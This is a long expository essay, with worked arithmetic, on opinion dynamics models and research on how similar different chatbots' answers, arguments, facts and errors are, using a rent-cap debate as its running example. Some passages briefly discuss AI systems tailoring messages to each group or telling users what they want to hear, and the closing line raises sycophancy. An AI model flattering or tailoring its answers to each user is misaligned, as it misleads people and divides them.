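Bounded confidence changes the four-arrangement example a good deal. Hegselmann and Krause's scale is half as long as the rent scale, so their consensus threshold of 0.25 corresponds to 0.5 on the rent scale. An average tenant, at +0.4, would listen to a chatbot at 0 or +0.3 but ignore one at −0.3. If opinions in each camp follow a bell curve, only about a fifth of tenants are moderate enough to listen to both partisan chatbots. For most of the others, consulting both has the same effect as consulting only the one closer to their own view.

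If everyone reacts like the average member of their camp, random assignment leaves a gap of 0.77, even wider than the 0.74 under sorting. Half the tenants get a chatbot they ignore and stay at +0.4, while the rest move to +0.37. The central chatbot still influences both camps and narrows the gap to 0.56. So once people distrust distant sources, a moderate source may reduce division more than a balanced pair of partisan ones.

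The main objection to bounded confidence models is that their results depend heavily on the confidence threshold, which is hard to measure and surely differs between people. Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, gave people different thresholds and found that this can make consensus easier to reach. They also added a mass medium with a single message. For some parameter settings, the medium persuaded fewer people when its influence was too strong. A plausible reason is that it quickly pulls in people whose opinions are close to its message, before they can draw people with more distant opinions within its reach.

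People also probably don't entirely ignore a media source whose views are far from their own. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) keeps the threshold for conversations between people but lets everyone consult two opposed media sources. In a tenth of the steps, a person consults one of the two, and is more likely to choose the one closer to their own opinion. Someone at +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1 chooses the positive source 88% of the time, while someone at 0 chooses each equally often.

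In simulations without media, low conversation thresholds left three or more camps, but with the two sources there were never more than two camps. When the sources stood at −0.5 and +0.5, people formed two camps if the conversation threshold was below about 0.5 and one group if it was higher. That single group drifted slowly from the middle towards one of the sources, because a group that happens to lean slightly one way consults that side's source more often. Two equal and opposite sources can therefore still pull the public to one side, and which side seems to depend largely on luck.

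### How copying can leave differences in place

Opinions about rent caps usually come with opinions about many other things. In a simulation, the political scientist Axelrod (1995) represented a culture as a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, each with several possible values, called traits. He wanted to know why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. His book *The Complexity of Cooperation* describes the simulation in detail.

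The simulation has 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid, and each village has a five-digit culture, one digit per feature. At each step, the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, the village copies one of the neighbour's digits that differs from its own. For example, a village with culture 82330 shares the last two digits with a neighbour with culture 67730, so they interact with 40% probability. If the village copies the first digit, its culture becomes 62330, and the probability rises to 60%.

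Change stops when all neighbours are either identical or have nothing in common. With ten possible traits per feature, the median result of 100 runs was three regions, each internally uniform. Only 14% of the runs ended with a single culture. Axelrod called this pattern local convergence and global polarization. It resembles the sorted arrangement in the rent example, where each camp becomes more uniform but the camps still differ.

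More traits per feature led to more regions, but more features led to fewer. There were 3.2 regions on average with five features and one with ten, because neighbours with more features are more likely to share at least one trait, and one shared trait is enough for them to interact. Contact over longer distances also reduced the number of regions. Averaged across several kinds of culture, there were 3.4 regions when each village could interact with 4 neighbours and 1.5 when it could interact with 12.

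The most damaging objection is that this diversity collapses if people occasionally change at random. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, repeated the simulation with fifteen traits per feature. The largest region covered 49% of the villages on average without random changes, and 99.5% when villages had a one-in-a-million chance of changing a trait at each step. A random change sometimes gives two completely different neighbours something in common, which lets them interact, and copying then makes them more alike. If random changes are frequent, no stable regions form.

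Flache and Macy argue that the problem comes from having villages influence each other one at a time. In their version, a village considers several neighbours together and adopts their most common trait. A village that deviates alone then usually reverts before the change can spread, so separate cultures survive much better. This restores Axelrod's result but makes it less attractive, because the groups stay different by discouraging their own members from experimenting.

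It also suggests that a chatbot could have quite different effects in different settings. A tenant who learns a landlord's argument from a chatbot now has something in common with landlords, like a village after a random change. The argument may spread if she mostly talks to one person at a time, but if she belongs to a close group of tenants who all disagree, they may well talk her out of it.

### Diversity that lasts long enough

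In Hegselmann and Krause's simulations, and in Axelrod's, no opinion is better than any other, so they can't show whether a group ends up with the right one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a model that can show this. Scientists choose between two methods, using whichever currently looks better based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that in some circumstances such a community identifies the better method more reliably, but more slowly, when its members know less about each other's results.

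The reason is the same as in the restaurant example, where a few early disappointments could put everyone off the better choice. In a medical example that shows the size of the effect, an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients, and a new one cures 55%, though nobody knows that yet. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and they drop it if it cures fewer than half of the patients whose results they see. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that it cures fewer than 50 of the 100 patients and all ten doctors drop it. If each doctor sees only their own results, each has a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do so is less than one in 100,000.

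The doctors who continue will eventually have strong evidence, but it benefits the others only if they hear about it. If the doctors never share their results, about a quarter of them may go on using the worse treatment. Zollman therefore concluded in 2010 that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for good ideas to get a fair test and then gives way to agreement. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, a community can achieve this by limiting communication or by having some scientists who are dogmatic enough to keep working on an unpopular theory. Either can help, but combining them is likely to do harm, because the dogmatic scientists then never hear the evidence that could change their minds.

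The main objection is that limiting communication helps only under some of the simulation's settings, as *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found. In the doctors' example, if the new treatment cured 80% of patients, pooled results would almost never mislead anyone, and keeping the doctors apart would only delay the treatment's adoption. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that ways of producing diversity can do harm when they prevent quick agreement on a successful theory.

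The broader idea that temporary diversity helps groups solve problems has held up better. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different ways of improving a group's solutions work by keeping several candidate solutions under consideration for longer. These include sparse social networks, errors in communication and inertia.

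For factual questions about rent caps, this sets a fairly demanding standard for diversity among chatbots. Diversity helps if different chatbots lead cities to try different policies and the cities then compare the results. If tenants and landlords each stay with their own chatbot and dismiss the other side's evidence, that comparison never happens. Most people who ask a chatbot about rent caps also run no experiments, so they add no new evidence however many chatbots there are.

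### Trusting the source instead of checking the claim

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) pointed out that most theories of polarization deal with only a single belief. Such theories can't explain why someone's opinion on rent caps often helps to predict their opinion on climate policy. *The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* (Jansson and Hattiangadi, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require people to be irrational or to have separate social circles.

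They distinguish two ways of deciding what to believe. With content filtering, people check whether a new claim fits with what they already believe. With source filtering, they check whether they trust the person who makes it, and they trust people whose beliefs are consistent with their own. Source filtering is often sensible. Most tenants can't evaluate a study of housing supply, but they can tell whether its author seems reliable on other subjects.

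In the simulations, source filtering quickly produced two large groups that disagreed about everything, including topics that were unrelated at the start. Suppose that, by chance, people who favour rent caps are slightly more likely to favour nuclear power. Newcomers who trust them on rent will tend to pick up both opinions, which makes the combination more common and a better sign of whom to trust. Content filtering could also produce opposed groups, but their beliefs still followed the logical or factual connections between topics.

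Evidence can spread these bundles instead of breaking them up. If the facts clearly favour one group's position on one topic, that group gains credibility, and its unrelated beliefs can spread too. A chatbot answers questions on almost every topic, so a user who comes to trust it because it agrees with her about rent might adopt its other positions in the same way. Jansson and Hattiangadi themselves draw a comparison with collaborative filtering, in which online platforms recommend what similar users liked. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking*, Jansson suggests that the theory could explain how algorithms reinforce polarization.

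Other processes can produce the same two camps, so this is only a possible explanation. In a later paper, *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, Michaud and Jansson (2026) describe three ways two groups can move apart. People may favour content that fits their views even when everyone receives the same message, they may get their messages mainly from their own side, or an AI system may tailor one common message to each group. An AI system that only rewrites what people send, for instance by making every post more extreme, can't separate the groups by itself if everyone then reads the same mixture.

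A tailored message depends on τ, the weight it gives the receiver's own position, and β, how strongly it exaggerates a slight lean. Suppose tenants average +0.1 and landlords −0.1, so the common message is at 0. With τ = 0.6, the tenants' version is at 0.06 before exaggeration, and β = 2 raises it to about 0.12. This is further out than the tenants' own average, so the message pulls them outwards. The gap between the groups grows whenever β × τ is greater than 1. Without exaggeration, full tailoring (τ = 1) would leave people where they were.

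In this example, the groups would move out to about ±0.66 if they were perfectly balanced, but the slightest imbalance would eventually end the split by sending both to the same side. With τ = 0.8, the split would survive small imbalances. Michaud and Jansson found more generally that polarization can first appear as an unstable balance and become stable only when the process behind it is stronger.

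With sorting instead of tailoring, let η be the share of the difference between the groups that remains in the messages they receive. The gap grows if β × η is greater than 1. In the simplest version, the equations for the two groups' averages are the same as for tailoring, with η in place of τ. More complicated versions behave differently, for example in which starting opinions lead to agreement and which to a split. But someone who saw only that tenants and landlords had moved apart couldn't tell whether they had chosen different chatbots or one chatbot had told each group what it wanted to hear.

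## How similar different models' open-ended answers are

The arithmetic in the last section assumed a given distance between two chatbots. Real chatbots answer in paragraphs, and two paragraphs can share a topic, style, idea or conclusion without sharing the others. Most researchers who compare models have used open-ended requests, such as a slogan, a metaphor or an opinion essay, because these have many good answers. If models answer even these requests alike, switching between models won't give a user much variety.

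### Turning similarity into a number

The usual method starts with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers then calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their score is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96.

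Part of a similarity score can come from what all answers to a request share, such as the topic, the language and a chatbot's polite tone, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts are 80% the same. If the shared part makes up 70% of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts are completely unrelated to each other, any two answers will score exactly 0.7, even if no two contain the same idea. A score therefore means little without a baseline, such as how high answers with different ideas would score, or how high people's answers would.

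### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature that allowed substantial randomness.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese provider, and GPT-4o, from an American one, averaged 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth, but this is weak evidence about competing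 products because the models belong to the same family.

In the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional chart and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

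The baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request at least share a topic, so almost any sensible set of them would be more similar than that, including a set written by people.

### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, retested these results. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. They also analysed answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models.

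They found that the two clusters were an artifact of the chart, which leaves out most of the variation. To avoid relying on vectors, they had another model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and note what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images appeared less often. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers used several metaphors. In the original team's data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%.

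This corrects the description but doesn't suggest that the models' answers are much more varied, since one dominant metaphor is less variety than two. Much of the long tail came from five models that often replied with several options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

Answers also vary more on some topics than they do on time. In a sample of answers for each topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature.

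Schaeffer and colleagues then built a better baseline from pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs in two ways, by grouping the vectors and by having a model label the ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
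| Same request, different models (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, same model (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 0.805 |

The rows come from different sets of models and requests, so small differences between them mean little. The least similar pairs of models in the original study scored about the same as two answers with different ideas. Similarity was also a rather weak guide to whether two answers shared an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair didn't, the pair that did had the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

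Some repetition remains under the stricter test. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, in which single models answered the same request repeatedly, 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% or 32% did, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified them. High scores were therefore two to three times as common as they would be if every pair contained different ideas. Because each pair came from a single model, this is better evidence of repetition within a model than across models.

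The finding about eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model had an entirely distinct style, and from about 22 of the 25 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

The variance in the new data can be split in the same way as the variance in tenants' and landlords' opinions, with models in place of camps. Averaged over the 12 topics, about 56% of the variance was within models and 44% was between them. The published figures imply that answers from two different models had an average similarity of about 0.65, compared with 0.805 for two answers from the same model. Someone looking for variety would therefore do better to switch models than to ask the same one again. Part of the difference between models is only in format, though.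 Three of Google's models usually answered the request about time with a list of metaphors to choose from, and OpenAI's never did. On that request, the average similarity between models was about 0.69, even though four answers in five mentioned a river.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of choosing each next word that is meant to add variety, and most pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. They concluded that providers need to change how they train models, partly because other fixes leave users to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others, and that nobody has shown that min-p adds variety.

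### Comparisons with people

Neither team compared the models' answers with people's. This matters for the river metaphor because people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a model that does so may simply be writing as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), an early version of a study later published in *PNAS Nexus*. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026), 102 people and 22 models took three tests of verbal creativity. They listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork, wrote chains of words in which each led to the next, and named ten nouns as unrelated as possible. On most tasks, the models did as well as the average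 person or slightly better. But the models' answers were much more alike than people's, especially when the models came from the same company. The difference remained when Wenger and Kenett accounted for related models and for how models structure their answers.

These tests have a proper baseline, but listing uses for a fork is very different from giving an opinion about rent caps. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to political opinion by using 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which invited contributors answered a contested question in short essays. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, wrote essays on the same questions. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether arguments substantially overlapped. Two human annotators each agreed with this model's judgments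 on 93% of the pairs they checked.

An argument counted as unique if it overlapped with no other argument in a sample from the same group, and the samples for people and models were the same size. By this measure, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In 61 debates with longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. The gap was also large in recent debates, most of which were too new to be in the training text of three of the five models, so the models probably weren't just repeating essays they were trained on.

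One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, the history of soap advertising and cultural differences.

The study's design probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Editors who invite people to a debate presumably want them to disagree, so a random group of readers would repeat each other more. Kim and colleagues also chose one representative argument for each model from several attempts, which hides some of the variety within a model. But these design choices seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People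 more often mentioned a particular case, such as the flooding after Hurricane Sandy, while models referred to "research" or recommended a balanced framework.

In another test, the models received the main argument, tone and anonymized biography of one of the human writers, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective. When five models imitated the same writer, 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% when one model imitated several writers. Changing the person therefore produced more variety than changing the model, though both produced much less than the human writers did. For the landlord and the tenant, the information each chatbot has about its user may therefore matter more than which chatbot they choose.

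### Asking for variety

Asking for less predictable answers helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid what most models would write. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the labelling model could classify fewer answers with these wordings, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Most of the added variety was among answers from the same model. Differences between models increased less, and on one of three measures they didn't increase at all.

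When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and creative, individual answers became slightly more original, but the models remained about as similar to each other as before. Raising the temperature added variety but soon produced gibberish. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models for inventive solutions. Some prompts led to rarer ideas, but models from different providers still favoured the same kinds of digital technology.

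Kim and colleagues got more varied arguments when they asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is higher than the human share. But no human writer had made many of these new arguments, and a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people made. Together, the five models produced 73.9% of the human arguments, including nearly all of those made by several people but only about two thirds of those made by only one writer.

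This is some of the best evidence that having several models adds something. A tenant who asks five chatbots whether rent caps are a good idea may well get the same cautious argument five times. If she asks each for several different arguments, she will probably learn more than any one of them could tell her. But she has to know to ask, and she is most likely to miss the unusual arguments, which are also the hardest for her to find on her own.

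### The range of facts

Metaphors and essays test invention, but people also ask chatbots for information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured how many different factual claims a model makes about a topic when people ask about it in many ways. They put 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, to 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They then split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of claims:

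effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is group i's share of all claims. This formula gives rare items more weight than the one used earlier for market shares. If one group makes up 85% of claims and three others make up 5% each, the effective number is about 1.8, compared with 1.4 under the earlier formula.

Diversity generally rose from one generation of models to the next, except in the Qwen family, which counts against the fear that models are steadily narrowing. But every model was less diverse than an ordinary web search. The most diverse, GPT-5, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, about 16% fewer than the 3,110 in up to 40 pages of Google results. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), slightly overstates GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7%, which is actually how much more diverse the search results were than GPT-5.

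Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. Giving a model web pages to draw on made its answers considerably more diverse. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit may shrink if more of the web's text comes from language models.

The study measured the range of claims each model made, but not how much the models overlapped. Two models that each made 2,600 different claims about rent control could have made the same ones. The count also includes false claims as well as true ones, so a higher number isn't always better. Nobody sees the whole range, either. A landlord who asks one question reads a few paragraphs, though he probably wouldn't have read 40 web pages instead.

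Wright and colleagues found one sign of a gap that many models share. They compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three. All the requests were in English, so requests in another language might produce a different result.

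### Why the answers converge

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgments, lists the common explanations for why different models give similar answers. Providers train on overlapping collections of web text, many of them derived from the public archive Common Crawl. They also use similar designs, train their models to predict the next token, and refine them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another learns from, as a further cause, but they can't test this because most providers keep their training data secret.

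Some developers publish their models at every stage of training, so researchers can see when answers start to repeat. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) checked this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using four models from the OLMo and Tülu families and the same 100 requests as Jiang and colleagues. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, its answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Later preference training raised this only slightly. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at every stage.

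Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning had taught the models to repeat themselves or had exposed habits they already had. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. The model still developed favourites, such as comparing time to a river. They then added one new metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the model's favourite image, the image's share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%. One example of a very unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model adopted the sandwich image only after five to seven repetitions.

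Base models also converged, without any further training, when prompted to write like an assistant. They produced a wide range of images when simply asked to complete a sentence about time. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers. This suggests that Llama had already acquired a strong preference for that metaphor in pre-training.

These experiments mostly explain why a single model repeats itself, so agreement between models needs further explanation. With the same prompt, the base models of OLMo and Qwen preferred a thief to a river. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different favourite for nostalgia. Shared web text can explain why models choose from the same few clichés, but apparently not always why they favour a particular one. A preliminary check also suggested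 that an image's frequency in the training text isn't enough to predict a model's favourite. The detailed experiments used only metaphors and fairly small models, so models' opinions about policy may develop differently.

For synthetic data, the sandwich experiment suggests that a few borrowed examples mainly strengthen preferences a model already has. But providers may use many more, and enough repetition did introduce a new image. If many providers train on text from the same few models, their own models could come to share habits that weren't in the original web text.

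Preference training probably adds to the convergence without being its main source. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models of the kind providers use in preference training. All six preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones in roughly 60% to 75% of debates. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers, and found that automatic scores matched the average human rating less well when the raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally.

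If most of the convergence does begin in pre-training, a new provider that trains its model on the same web text will probably get much the same range of answers, whatever instructions it adds. It could easily make its chatbot favour landlords, but the chatbot would probably defend them with arguments that the other models can also produce.

### From similar answers to similar beliefs

A similarity score doesn't show which side an answer takes. Two essays about rent caps could discuss tenants, owners and housing supply in almost the same words but reach opposite conclusions, and an embedding model might well rate them as similar. Two others could look quite different and both recommend voting against the cap. To find out whether models agree on facts or politics, researchers have to compare the models' positions directly.

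Similar arguments matter more for belief than similar metaphors. Describing time as a river doesn't change anyone's politics, but people can't be persuaded by an argument they never come across. If several chatbots all leave out the point about children staying at the same school, consulting more than one doesn't help, though people might still hear it from a neighbour or read it in a newspaper. The loss therefore depends on what else people read, and on what they would have read if they hadn't asked a chatbot.

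Even identical answers may not produce identical beliefs, because a landlord may reject an answer about a rent cap that a tenant accepts. Experiments with users would be needed to measure how much weight each gives to the answer. They might also adopt a chatbot's reasons without changing their minds. Both could write to the city council about balancing affordability with investment, in nearly the same words, one in favour of the cap and one against. An opinion poll would find them as far apart as before, but the council would hear fewer of their own original reasons.

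## How far models agree on facts and on political questions

Exam questions give the simplest comparison of models' positions, because every model chooses from the same list of answers. But two good models will agree on most questions just because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

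On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Mistakes were more alike when two models came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. They were also more alike when both models were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these other similarities.

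Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers look right to almost anyone. A class of students would also match more often than chance. If the answer key contains a mistake, the best models may all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. Plausible wrong options also seem to matter in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

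Kohli's finding that nine models are worth only about two independent ones came from the formula for shared errors. The models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

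With the same correlation, five models would be equivalent to about 1.95 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. People also make the same mistakes, but less often. On three tasks of this kind, the effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which covers a very different task, five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

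Someone who asks several chatbots the same factual question and believes the majority may gain very little over asking the best one. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best model got 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. But most people don't know which model is best for their question, and agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent models of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

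Choosing models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true. They measured false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim, so that someone who compares them gets no warning. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

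false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of the false claims they see about rent caps. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family, that figure rises to 9.8%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, it is 8.2%. Improving accuracy reduces false agreement more than adding variety does in this example. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model's error rate fell from 20% to 15%, both would accept the same false claim 6.8% of the time.

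Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. False agreement was 9.8% between models in the same family and 8.9% between models from different families. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

### Two fact-checkers on one platform

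Fixed claims and exam questions are more clear-cut than most of what people want to check. On X, Elon Musk's social network, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to two such bots between February and September 2025. The bots were Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, made by an AI search company. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

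When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply.

The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the professionals' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7%. The professionals matched each other only 64.0% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from the posts, which can be vague or partly true. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the professionals more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other.

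This is more disagreement than the exam results might suggest. Part of it may come from the selection of posts, since people may ask both bots about a post because the case is difficult. The gap between the two forms of Grok also suggests that how a company sets up its product affects its answers, in addition to what the model has learned. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly reports that 15 models, tested on more than 6,000 political claims, did better when given selected evidence. Two bots that contradict each other may therefore just have found different web pages. A reader can still take the disagreement as a useful sign that the claim needs checking, but not as two considered views of it.

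People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true for Perplexity. Yet both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done in earlier research. Users from both parties also asked more often about posts by Republicans.

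Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the bots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. This resembles source filtering, in which people judge a claim by who makes it. Competing chatbots can therefore divide their readers through reputation alone, even when their answers agree.

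Bots may also replace a more varied source. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their expected trends in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Renault and colleagues also noticed a drop, though they don't claim that Grok caused it. If it did, answers from one or two programs have replaced the judgments of many people.

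### The case for a shared picture of reality

In *Pro-social media*, the writer Dylan Matthews thinks that this sort of use could do a lot of good. He divides communication technologies into those that make people's sense of reality diverge and those that make it converge. The printing press made it diverge, because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. Social media also makes it diverge. American network television made it converge, since in the mid-1960s 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three news programmes.

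Matthews groups language models with television because providers train them on very similar text, and a model behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context. His example is the fatal shooting of a driver, Renee Good, by an immigration officer in Minneapolis. People on X argued about the video, and some asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives. Although Grok's owner is openly political, Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

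The philosopher Dan Williams extends the argument to argue that language models return influence to experts. Matthews quotes him as writing that "social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it". Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade* summarizes his reasons. Social media rewards whatever holds people's attention, whereas AI providers sell accuracy and usefulness. A chatbot is also polite and can respond to one person's doubts, which a newspaper or broadcaster can't do. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of the models.

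There is some evidence that rival chatbots share a picture of reality. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times column from March 2026, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics. He found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. An article in UnHerd dismissed the analysis as "at best, questionable". Even if the method was sound, a nudge within a conversation does not establish a lasting change in public opinion. The fact-checks on X are better evidence, because Grok and Perplexity both rated Republican-leaning posts as less accurate, despite Grok's owner and its mostly Republican users. But the two bots also contradicted each other about one time in seven.

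Matthews himself raises the good objection that network television produced a limited and slanted consensus. The networks relied heavily on official sources, and in 1961 CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in Alabama. Smith's opinions were acceptable on air a few years later. Viewers who compared the three networks in 1961 would have had little chance of noticing what all three left out. Matthews also worries that AI sycophancy could give each user a different reality after all.

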